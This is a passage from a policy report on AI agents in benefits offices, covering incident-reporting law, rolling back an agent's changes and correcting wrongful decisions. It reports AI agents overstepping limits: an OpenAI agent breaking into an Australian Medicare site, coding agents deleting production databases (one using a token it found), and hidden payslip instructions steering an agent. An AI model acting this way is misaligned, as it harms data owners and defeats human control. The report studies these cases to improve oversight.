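On the narrow reading, the office's security did not fail. The agent logged in under its own ID and edited a field it had permission to edit. It entered the wrong figure, but the GDPR covers that under its separate rule on accuracy. If every wrong entry were a breach, the office would have to record one whenever a clerk mistyped a salary, because the GDPR requires organisations to document even the breaches they need not report.

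The broad reading is based on the purpose of security under the GDPR, which requires measures to protect the integrity of personal data, including against accidental damage. European data protection authorities therefore recognise "integrity breaches", in which someone alters data by accident or without authority. An office that lets software change thousands of income records with no limit, approval step or alarm has arguably failed to secure that data. The clerk's typing error differs because ordinary safeguards would contain it.

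The narrow reading fits the wording better in the original case, because an alteration is not enough without some failure of security. Small changes to the facts would change the answer.

| What happened | Is it a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads a payslip and has permission to record the result | Probably not |
| The agent gets around a rule that a person must approve any large change in income | Probably, because a control on alterations failed |
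| A claimant's payslip contains hidden instructions that make the agent change another person's record | Yes |
| The agent puts one claimant's income in a letter to another | Yes, because it disclosed personal data |

An office may not know on 12 March which row applies. Staff might first blame a misreading, then find hidden instructions in a payslip a week later. The GDPR lets an organisation provide information in phases, so an office with real doubts can send a short notice by 15 March and correct it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving organisations 96 hours to report and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

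### Cyber rules that do not require an attacker

EU cybersecurity law may fit the payslip error better than data breach law does. The NIS2 Directive, which EU countries carry out through their own laws, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition does not require a breach of security or a hostile act. NIS2 covers central government bodies, and each country can decide whether to include local ones.

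Only significant incidents must be reported. An incident can qualify by severely disrupting the organisation's services or by causing other people considerable damage. The 900 wrong payment cuts might meet the second test. The office would then have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. In the hypothetical case, these deadlines are 13 March, 15 March and 15 April.

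It is worth checking whether NIS2 covers an error in March 2027, when the AI Act's reporting duty would not yet apply. A national cyber team might well reply that a wrong income is a benefits problem. That would be a reasonable objection, because its analysts know how to trace an intruder but have no particular expertise in pay periods.

Suppliers have a separate reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their digital products since 11 September 2026. This duty does not cover defects that don't affect security, such as a payslip reader confusing months with weeks.

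The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to report significant incidents within 72 hours. This duty does not apply to a benefits office. Government departments report cyber attacks to central security teams as a matter of policy, but that policy also does not cover mistakes an AI agent makes without being attacked.

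The UK also has no scheme for AI incidents in general, a gap that MPs on the business committee pointed out in November 2026. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments publish descriptions of certain algorithmic tools, including what each tool does and who is responsible for it. A department could publish an accurate entry for the payment agent without mentioning the events of March.

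### What US agencies must report

Under US federal guidelines, a federal agency must notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within one hour after its main security team identifies an incident that may have compromised a federal information system. If the incident is "major", the agency must also tell Congress within seven days.

GSA's AI clause takes its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, the statute behind these rules. An agency could again argue that a wrongful benefit cut fits the definition because it breaks the law. That would be a strained reading of a security statute, and nothing suggests that agencies report ordinary payment errors to CISA.

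OMB memorandum M-17-12, issued in 2017, sets separate rules for privacy breaches. It defines a breach as a case where someone other than an authorised user may have gained access to personal information, or where an authorised user accessed it for an unauthorised purpose. The payment agent was authorised and was doing its assigned work, so M-17-12 excludes the error more clearly than the GDPR does. Its definition is much more about who sees personal information than about whether the information stays correct.

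Under M-25-21, an agency that finds harmful effects from high-impact AI has no duty to tell OMB, Congress or the public about the particular incident. The memorandum does require agencies to monitor high-impact AI for such effects, publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and report waivers of the minimum practices to OMB. The supplier's 72-hour notice under the GSA clause does not fill this gap, since it covers security incidents and goes to the government.

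One federal law does cover errors that are neither breaches nor attacks. The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 defines an improper payment as any payment in the wrong amount, including an underpayment. Agencies must estimate improper payments in programmes where the risk is significant, generally once a year from a sample of payments, and publish the results. The 900 cuts might appear many months later as a small rise in the underpayment rate, with nothing to show that one agent caused them on one day. An error at a state benefits office might reach federal statistics in the same way, if the money came from a federal programme.

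In the United States, no general federal rule requires an agency to promptly report a harmful AI error that involves neither a breach nor an attack.

### The hypothetical case under all three systems

The table assumes that staff discovered the error on 12 March 2028 and that the agent is new enough for the AI Act to apply.

| Rule | Does the payslip error trigger it? | Deadline | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
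| EU, AI Act, deployer | Arguably, if 900 cuts are "large scale" | 13 March | Provider and national authority |
| EU, AI Act, provider | Arguably, on the same condition | 27 March | National authority or AI Office |
| EU, NIS2 | Arguably, for central government | 13 March, then 15 March | National cyber team or authority |
| EU and UK, GDPR | Probably not | 15 March | Data protection regulator |
| UK, AI-specific scheme | None exists | None | Nobody |
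| US, security incidents | Probably not | One hour after identification | CISA |
| US, privacy breaches | No | None | Nobody |
| US, M-25-21 | No incident duty | None | Nobody |

A British or American office could therefore discover the error, fix the agent and tell no outside body without clearly breaking a reporting rule. An EU office would have to work out whether the error met several uncertain definitions, each requiring a report to a different body, in the same few days it had to stop the next payment run.

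None of the reports under the EU's AI Act goes to claimants, but two other rules in the table could require the office to contact them directly. Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people without undue delay about a breach likely to put them at high risk. That duty arises only on the broad reading, and the office would then have to consider all 1,200 people, including the 300 whose payments have not changed yet. Under NIS2, an organisation must, where appropriate, tell the people who use its services about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt those services. A central government office might therefore have to write to the 900, if the error counts as a significant incident.

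The 900 people have already received a letter saying that their payments would fall. Someone who does not notice that the income in it is wrong may spend less on food. Unless the GDPR or NIS2 duty applies, under these reporting rules the benefits office decides whether to send a correction, although other law on benefit decisions may require one.

### How the OECD and Australia fill some of the gaps

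The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses wider definitions than the EU. It counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. It calls only more severe incidents "serious". The European Commission notes that the OECD classifies an event that could have caused harm but did not as an "AI hazard".

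Under these definitions, the 900 wrong cuts in the hypothetical case are an incident, whether or not anyone considers them large-scale. If an alarm had paused the agent after 20 wrong incomes and staff had corrected them before the payment run, the event would have been a hazard. The AI Act would not have required a report of that hazard, because an event counts as a serious incident only if it actually leads to one of the four harms.

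The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can compare reports. The European Commission says it wants to align its own scheme with the OECD's where possible. The OECD framework does not oblige a benefits office to report anything, but a government could use it instead of designing its own form, and an office could use the same categories in an internal register.

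Australia's policy on AI in government covers how an agency handles incidents internally. Staff must have a clear way to report AI incidents, and a senior executive or governance body must oversee the repair. The caseworker who noticed the payslip error would know whom to tell, without anyone having to argue over whether it was a breach. But the policy relies on the agency to judge itself, and Robodebt's officials already had plenty of internal warnings.

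### The Medicare portal breach: 83 days without notice

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government was not notified until September. The agent belonged to the American company OpenAI and had no connection with the public body it affected, so the government was the victim rather than the deployer.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data.

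OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. At 2.42am on 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They started to validate it after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

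| Stage | Length of delay | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring of the agent |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed contact point and rules on escalation |

A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have ended on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI wrote. That would have been a real improvement, but the agent's actions had already gone unrecorded for almost eight weeks. A duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not speed up detection, and it gives a company that fears reporting a reason not to look closely for incidents.

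A data breach rule might not have required notice of the incident, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records or other personal information. The company told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

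In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also found that official procedures worked well for malicious attacks, but that officials were slow to consider the wider implications of this incident because they were unsure whether an agent that broke in while researching health spending was something new.

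The review recommended that Australia consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. This would cover cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age reports that the government's planned regulator could penalise AI companies that do not rapidly report cybersecurity incidents. That would address a future OpenAI breach, but a public body whose agent misread payslips might still have nobody to tell, because it is not an AI company and the error is not a cybersecurity incident.

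The EU already has a separate requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this requirement covered the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but might not cover future incidents. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

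### Should public bodies have to report every harmful error?

A general duty would require a public body to report any AI error that harmed people, whether or not it involved a security failure. Some versions would also require it to report near misses.

The main argument for reporting incidents to a central body is that no single office can see a pattern across offices. If a supplier's update makes the same agent misread payslips in 12 towns, each town may treat the fault as its own. A central body that received three similar reports could warn the other nine. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they reveal the fault before anyone loses money. Aviation has relied on such reports for decades. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls confidentially to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them.

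Incentives also discourage reporting. The public body looks bad if it reports an error, and the supplier may lose business, while the people affected often don't know that software was involved. The wrong suspensions in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, for instance, became public only when auditors examined the later rollout.

The strongest practical objection is volume. The agent in the sampling example, which made 20 errors a day, would make about 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the office reported each error separately, the authority would soon stop reading the reports. The caseworkers who repair the records might also have to write the reports. The European Commission therefore has a fair reason to want a filter, but "large scale" is a poor filter if its meaning is unclear.

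Compulsory reporting can also make people defensive. A caseworker who expects every near miss to reach a regulator may correct the file without telling anyone. The aviation scheme reduces this problem by separating learning from punishment. A benefits authority would find it harder to keep the two apart, because claimants have a legitimate interest in knowing about mistakes in their own cases.

A legal duty to report does not guarantee prompt notice. Services Australia, which waited 83 days for OpenAI's email, has long had to report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator. It reported 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after it learned of the breach. These figures come from iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, which draws on an audit by the ANAO, Australia's national audit office.

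These objections are much stronger against reporting every error in the same way than against reporting at all. A government could require a prompt report when one cause has wrongly changed, say, 50 people's payments or has seriously harmed even one person. Offices could record smaller errors and near misses in a register and send a summary every three months. The 12 March error would then need a prompt report, while an alarm that stopped the agent after 20 harmless changes would go into the summary. The threshold of 50 is arbitrary, but staff can check it on the day they find the fault, without first deciding whether a misread payslip is a breach of security.

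## Undoing an agent's changes to records, payments and letters

The benefits office still has 1,200 wrong incomes in its database, 900 people on reduced payments and 150 false debts, whether or not it reports the error it found on 12 March. Restoring the old figures is only part of the rollback, because claimants, caseworkers and other systems have been acting on the wrong ones for nine days.

### Restoring the agent and restoring the data

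Software companies often use "rollback" to mean reinstalling an earlier version of a program. If an update to the model caused the error, reinstalling the February version would make the agent read payslips correctly again, but all 1,200 incomes would stay wrong. A supplier that promises "rollback within four hours" may be promising only to get the agent working again.

Restoring an agent can also cause new errors. Developers often save an agent's working state at intervals so that it can resume after a crash. An agent restored to its state of 2 March has no record of what it did on 3 March and may do it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which restoring saved states led to a double payment. To prevent this, the office needs a separate list of actions that have taken effect, and the agent must check that list before it acts.

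Some research systems, such as *AgentRewind* (2026), restore the agent and its surroundings together. This works as long as the software controls everything the agent has changed, but it does not control a claimant's bank account.

### Which actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them. For an exact reversal, they set three conditions. Someone must have saved the old state in full, whoever makes the repair must already have permission to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Applied to a benefits office, their main categories look like this:

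| Type of action | Example | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing an income in a record that keeps its old versions | Put the right figure back |
| Compensable | Paying a claimant too little | Pay the difference |
| Irreversible | Sending a letter that the claimant has read, or disclosing an income to a former partner | Correct and explain, but not recall |

Two other categories cover actions that have no effect on other systems and actions that are hard to recover from because the repair needs a person or an outside process. A debt that the office has passed to a collection company might belong in the second.

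An action can move from one category to another within hours. The agent's change to a claimant's recorded income at 10:14 is reversible until the payment system uses the new figure. A letter is reversible while it is in the print queue, but not once the claimant has opened it.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. These labels are rough. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's suggestions, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than the draft labels had. An office that classifies its own agent's actions should expect similar disagreements, such as whether a late payment is compensable for someone who has already missed a rent payment.

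### Saved versions, held changes and delayed deletion

A database with a version history keeps the old version of a record whenever it adds a new one. If an agent records too high an income for a claimant, the office adds a third version with the right figure and keeps the agent's version as evidence. Each version needs an entry date and an effective date. If staff enter the right income on 13 March but forget to backdate it to 3 March, when the agent's figure took effect, the system will still treat the claimant as a high earner for those ten days.

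With staged changes, the agent prepares its edits, but they take effect only after someone has looked at a list of the differences and released them. An office that released the agent's changes each evening would have seen 1,200 incomes rise more than fourfold on one list. Staging delays payment increases for people who should get them, but the office could avoid this by holding only the changes that reduce a payment.

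Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The agent had found an access token on a user's computer and used it to send the request directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway already had a 48-hour delay in which customers could undo a deletion, but it applied only to deletions made through the website (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway recovered the data and now applies the delay to direct requests too.

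Benefits offices could easily have the same gap, because a confirmation box on a caseworker's screen does not slow down an agent that writes directly to the database.

### Why restoring a backup would cause more errors

The office probably has a backup from the night of 2 March, with every income correct as of that date. Suppose the agent makes 4,000 updates each working day and staff switch it off after seven working days. Restoring the backup would then remove all 28,000 updates, 1,200 wrong and 26,800 right, along with everything the caseworkers had entered since that night. The office would have to ask thousands of people to report their new jobs and addresses again.

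In a small test, Waghmare and Sufi edited a text file as an agent might, made a later edit as a second writer, and then tried to undo only the first edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work every time. A merge, which compares the versions and takes out only the agent's edit, kept the later work in all four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four cases where both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

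They got similar results with a database by reversing a change only if the row still held the value the agent had written. The tests were few and simple, and none had two people editing at the same moment, as might happen in a busy office. Still, the rule suits a benefits office well because it protects later changes without anyone having to read every file.

A backup is still useful as a reference. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a kind of recovery in which a customer can restore a database to a chosen moment as a separate copy while the live one keeps running. If the agent's log omitted the old incomes, staff could look them up in that copy and transfer only the ones they needed.

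This assumes the backup exists and works. On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online data courses, lost his database and its automatic backups when an AI agent ran one command. He describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems based on a file listing what exists.

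Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old file across, and the agent started using it without his noticing. The agent then told Terraform to destroy everything listed in the old file, which included the real course platform with two and a half years of students' work.

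Amazon's support staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent and never fully testing his backups. He now keeps some backups that Terraform does not manage, and every night an automatic process restores one and checks that it can be read. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him.

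A benefits office should copy the nightly test, and should make sure that its agent has no permission to delete backups.

### Copies in other systems

Benefits offices share income data. Suppose this one sends a file every night to local councils, which use it to decide who gets help with rent. On 3 March the file contains 1,200 wrong incomes, and by 12 March the councils have cut rent help for 200 people. Some of those 200 may be among the 300 people whose benefit payments never changed, so the office's own payment records would not identify them.

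Correcting the office's database does not correct the councils' copies. If the nightly file contains only that day's changes, the corrected incomes will look like new changes effective 13 March, and a council may conclude that 1,200 people took a large pay cut that day. The office has to tell the councils which figures were wrong and from what date. It also has to stop councils from sending the wrong incomes back in a later data exchange, which could overwrite the corrected ones.

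The office can do this quickly if it keeps a list of which bodies received which records and when. Without one, it would have to find out by asking.

### Compensating actions and their order

Programmers usually run compensating actions, such as a top-up for a short payment, in the reverse order of the original steps, which matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. The idea goes back to the "saga", a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long task into small steps and pairs each with an action that undoes it. For example, if a travel agent's software books a flight and then a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Researchers have since adapted sagas for AI agents, according to *POLAR* (2026).

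A benefits office needs to give the claimant the correct award, which it can calculate only from the correct income, so reversing every step is not enough. It therefore makes sense to stop the consequences in reverse order, starting with letters and payments that have not gone out, and then to redo the steps in their original order, starting with the income.

### The rollback of 12 March, step by step

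The numbers of later edits, payments and refunds below are invented, like the rest of the case.

1. **Freeze.** The office suspends the agent and holds its unsent letters, the collection of the 150 debts and the nightly file to the councils. It does not hold benefit payments, since that would leave people with no money at all. Anyone due a payment before the repair is finished gets the amount they were receiving on 2 March.

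2. **List the affected records.** Staff search the agent's log for payslips marked monthly that led to a weekly income. Of the 4,000 updates on 3 March, 1,200 match, and the other 2,800 stay as they are. The search would miss any case in which the agent had also written "weekly" in the log's description of the payslip. Staff therefore search the database for incomes that rose by a factor of about 4.33, which is 52 weeks divided by 12 months, and check those payslips too.

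3. **Separate later valid edits.** In 1,090 of the records, nobody has changed anything since the agent did. In 80, someone has changed another detail, such as an address, which the office keeps. In the remaining 30, someone has changed the income itself. Some of these people may have reported a new job, while others may have telephoned to complain and had the figure corrected. A caseworker reads all 30. At five minutes a file, checking all 1,200 by hand would have taken 100 hours.

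4. **Correct the 1,200 records.** For the first 1,170, a simple program enters the payslip figure as monthly income, effective from 3 March. This is better than copying back the old figure, which would be out of date for anyone who had a pay rise in February. Staff try the program on a copy of the database, then on 20 live records, before running it on the rest. The caseworker settles the other 30.

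5. **Recompute the 900 payments.** The office calculates each award again from the corrected record. It should not just reinstate the old amount, because someone who had a baby on 8 March may now be entitled to more. By 12 March, 620 people have received a short payment and are owed a top-up. The other 280 need only the right amount on their next payday. The office also recalculates the awards of the 300 people whose payments did not change, to confirm that they are correct.

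6. **Cancel the 150 debts.** The office does this before it sends any top-ups, or the payment system might deduct a false debt from the money. It has already collected something from 20 people and refunds them. If any of the 150 really were overpaid in the past, the office can open a new case using correct figures. Whether the original decisions remain legally valid until the office revokes them is a separate question.

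7. **Send the corrections.** All 900 people who received a letter about a cut get another explaining the mistake, the new amount and any top-up or cancelled debt. A text message can go out on the first day, telling people that the earlier letter was wrong. The full letter should wait until the new amount is certain, because a second wrong letter would be worse than a short delay. The office also sends the councils a list of the corrected incomes.

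8. **Reconcile the counts.** The office accounts for every action in the log:

| What the agent did | Number | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an income | 1,200 | 1,090 corrected; 80 corrected with later edits kept; 30 settled by a caseworker |
| Cut a payment | 900 | 620 topped up; 280 corrected before payday |
| Opened a debt | 150 | 130 cancelled; 20 cancelled and refunded |
| Sent a letter | 900 | 888 corrections delivered; 12 returned by the post, so staff telephone |

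If the payment line added up to 893, seven people would still be short of money, and staff could find them by comparing the two lists. Robodebt's refunds needed similar sorting on a much larger scale.

### Can agents undo their own work?

Research so far suggests that even an office short of staff would be unwise to give the repair to an agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing effects in the outside world, such as a payment, were rarer still.

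*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a change goes through but the confirmation gets lost. An agent then cannot tell whether it has made a payment, for example. Two small language models completed 84 per cent of tasks under normal conditions. After a lost confirmation, they succeeded only 47 per cent of the time on tasks they could normally do. When the software simply tried again, it repeated the action in 53 per cent of trials.

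More capable models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79 per cent of tasks normally, but with simple retrying they recovered in only 21 per cent of cases. Sah and colleagues attached a reference to each request and had every receiving system ignore requests whose reference it had already processed. This raised recovery to 97 per cent, with no duplicates. A benefits office should therefore give each of its 620 top-ups a unique reference and make sure the payment system checks it, whether an agent or a person sends the request.

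Interruptions halfway through a change were harder to handle. In four tasks of this kind, three of the recovery methods never succeeded. A fourth, which checked the other system's state before retrying, succeeded 26 per cent of the time, but all of its successes were on one task.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) present software that relies on the language model as little as they could manage when undoing an agent's actions. It logs each action and, if the task fails, runs the compensating actions in reverse order. In their hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people one by one. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Their system did this in two of three runs, the rival system SagaLLM in one, and ordinary agents in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs.

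Three runs are too few for a reliable success rate, and newer models may do better. But cancelling two flights is much easier than repairing 900 payments. Also, if the software cannot find a compensating action, it treats the original action as having had no side effects. This weakness matters for public bodies because the software could report a complete rollback even though 900 misleading letters had been delivered.

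Both experiments also began with a failure that the software could detect. On 3 March, however, every step succeeded, and nobody knew of the problem for nine days. For most of the repair, an ordinary program that applies one tested rule to 1,170 records is safer than an agent, because staff can check in advance exactly what it will do.

### What Canada and Australia ask for

Canada's guide has the clearest official advice on this subject. Under its principle of "recoverability", departments should design agents so that staff can pause or stop them and quickly return them to a safe and stable state. Departments should also have a recovery plan for unintended actions. The guide suggests that managers track the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of affected cases.

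When an agent's action cannot be fully undone, the guide calls for previews, human approvals and clear ways to withdraw or adjust the result or notify people of it. It also calls for a legal review to identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate because its actions cannot be fully undone, or where the law does not allow them to be reversed. For the payment agent, such a review might conclude that the agent can record incomes on its own but must not open debts, because a debt letter can frighten someone into paying before anyone finds the mistake.

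In the guide's case study of wrongly closed tickets, a fictional team prepares and tests a simple step for reopening tickets before launch. When the agent starts wrongly closing cases during a busy period, staff see every action in the log, reopen the affected cases and finish serving the clients. The most useful part of the example is testing the reopening step in advance, which takes little effort and which few offices would think to do. But a wrongly closed ticket is among the easiest agent errors to undo, because nobody in the example has lost money and reopening a ticket does not conflict with anyone else's later work.

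Australia's addendum is less clear. The Australian Government writes that agencies "must" build in fail-safes, such as automatic rollbacks. The addendum's introduction also mentions rollback and restoring "the last known safe state" when it summarises Criterion 147, which covers shutting a system down. But the Digital Transformation Agency's text of the criterion covers only ending the agent's processes and removing or reusing its memory, tools and logs, so an agency could comply without correcting any records.

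An automatic rollback can do damage if it comes late. Returning to the last safe state loses little in the first minutes after an error, but after nine days it would erase the 26,800 correct updates.

### Do US, UK or EU rules require restoration?

Some rules in all three jurisdictions go further than stopping the agent, although legislators did not write most of them with AI in mind.

In the EU and the UK, the GDPR's duty to correct inaccurate data comes closest to a duty to undo an agent's changes, and it covers all 1,200 incomes whether or not anyone complains. Article 19 also requires an organisation to tell everyone who received the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But it refers to corrections made under people's right to rectification, so an office that found the mistake itself might argue that it need not tell the councils. Article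 32 requires organisations to be able to restore access to personal data after a technical incident, where appropriate to the risk. This fits a deleted database better than a wrong income, which is still accessible.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" their output. This should give benefits offices a practical way to undo an agent's changes once the rules apply to them. However, the article covers what the system must make possible, and does not set a deadline for reversing a wrong output or explain how to reverse one that has already led to a payment.

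US federal agencies have comparable duties under the Privacy Act of 1974. They must keep the records they use for decisions about people accurate enough for those decisions to be fair, and people can ask for corrections. An agency that corrects a record on request must tell the other bodies to which it disclosed the record, if it had to log the disclosure. The Act protects citizens and permanent residents, and it generally does not cover state benefits offices. Federal security standards also require agencies to be able to return a system to a "known state" after a disruption, compromise or failure. An agency could meet that requirement with a full backup, but a full backup is not suited to correcting 1,200 misread payslips.

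These rules concern data and systems. An office could comply by correcting every recorded income on 13 March and still owe 620 people money, which they would have to claim under benefits law.

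## Correcting unlawful decisions and repaying people

On 13 March the benefits database can show a claimant's correct income while the decision that cut her payment is still in force. That decision is a legal act that fixes what the office owes her and starts the time limit for an appeal, so correcting the database does not undo it. After staff correct the error that caused the cut, by changing 1,300 a week back to 1,300 a month, someone with the legal power to replace the decision must still do so.

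If staff only set the balances of the 150 debts to zero, the office would collect nothing more, but its decisions that people had been overpaid would stay on file. A year later, a fraud investigator could read one of those decisions as a first offence.

### Decisions that bind until someone sets them aside

Most legal systems treat an official decision as binding, even if it is wrong, until a court or the body that made it changes it. Otherwise claimants and offices could choose which decisions to obey. This rule harms people who miss the appeal deadline, because a wrong decision can then become permanent.

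Unless the law lets an office revise its own decisions, it may have no authority to correct even an obvious mistake in a claim it has already decided. Benefits law therefore usually gives officials this power.

An agent can also produce an output that looks like a decision but isn't one in law. In *Pintarich* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt for a lump sum. He paid, and the office then demanded more interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that he could not rely on the letter because it was not a decision, as no official had gone through the mental process of making one. On that reasoning, the 900 cuts of 3 March would have no legal effect and the old awards would still stand, but claimants whose payments the agent had raised could not rely on the increases.

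Legislators can prevent this uncertainty. Under Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a computer can make a benefit decision if an official is responsible for its operation. The 900 cuts would then be real decisions, binding even though they were wrong. If an office had put nobody in charge of its agent, a claimant's lawyer could argue that the cuts were not real decisions.

### Notice and a hearing under the US Constitution

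The US Constitution bars governments from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts count a benefit that someone already receives as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a New York case, the Supreme Court held that officials must explain their reasons and offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments, because someone with no other income cannot wait months for a mistake to be corrected.

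Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed officials to stop a man's disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard

Eligibility for those disability benefits did not depend on financial need, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) pointed out in a case about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The hypothetical benefit is income-tested, so *Goldberg* is the closer precedent.

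An agent's log would give a court unusually good evidence on the risk of error, and an automatic alarm is a cheap extra safeguard.

The cuts might also have been unlawful because of their timing. With some exceptions, federal rules require states to give Medicaid recipients at least 10 days' notice before ending or reducing their benefits. In the hypothetical case, 620 people had received a reduced payment by 12 March, nine days after the agent sent its letters. Under a 10-day rule, those cuts would have come too early even if the agent had read every payslip correctly.

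A Medicaid recipient who asks for a hearing in time normally keeps the benefit until the hearing officer decides, unless the only dispute is about law or policy. A dispute over a misread payslip is about fact, so the benefit would continue. But if the recipient loses, the state may reclaim what it spent on the benefit in the meantime. The Florida court thought that warnings about repayment discouraged people from appealing decisions they did not understand.

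### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the home care of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. After the state changed the formula, many budgets fell, and the notices did not properly explain why. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered the state to restore the earlier budgets until it gave adequate notice, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2015. In 2016, the trial court found the formula itself so unreliable that its use violated due process. A settlement approved in 2017 required Idaho to develop a replacement.

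The order protected everyone in the class, including people who had never appealed. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida later explained that a single change had reduced the budgets, and that nobody disputed that the people affected still qualified for Medicaid. Restoring everyone's budget therefore carried little risk of paying people who were not entitled to anything.

### Florida's half a million terminations

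That risk was much greater in Florida. *Chianne D. v. Harris* was about notices, not an algorithm. The state had ended Medicaid coverage for about 500,000 people with letters that, in the court's words, "border on the incomprehensible". The letters did not give the income or household size that officials had used, so recipients could not check the result.

Florida replied that people could telephone, but the call centre blocked 54 per cent of calls, according to *Case Explainer* by Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), whose organisation helped to bring the case. Callers who got through spoke to staff with little training in Medicaid rules. The state's computer system also deleted the budget screen when it ended someone's coverage for financial reasons, so staff had to reconstruct the decision. The court quoted an older ruling that under such a procedure "only the aggressive receive their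 due process right" to know the reasons.

The enrollees argued that terminations without proper notice had no legal effect, so the state should reinstate everyone until it sent proper notices. The court refused because officials had assessed each household separately and many people had become ineligible. Instead, it ordered Florida to send corrective notices with the missing figures and to tell people that they could request a hearing and have their coverage restored while they waited. The state had to reinstate anyone who did not get a notice by the deadline, which made delay expensive.

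Florida had said it could not fix its confusing Medicaid termination notices, but under the court order it did so within months (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices*). A federal appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November (National Health Law Program, *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*). The state must now give people the figures behind an income-based decision before it ends their coverage (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*).

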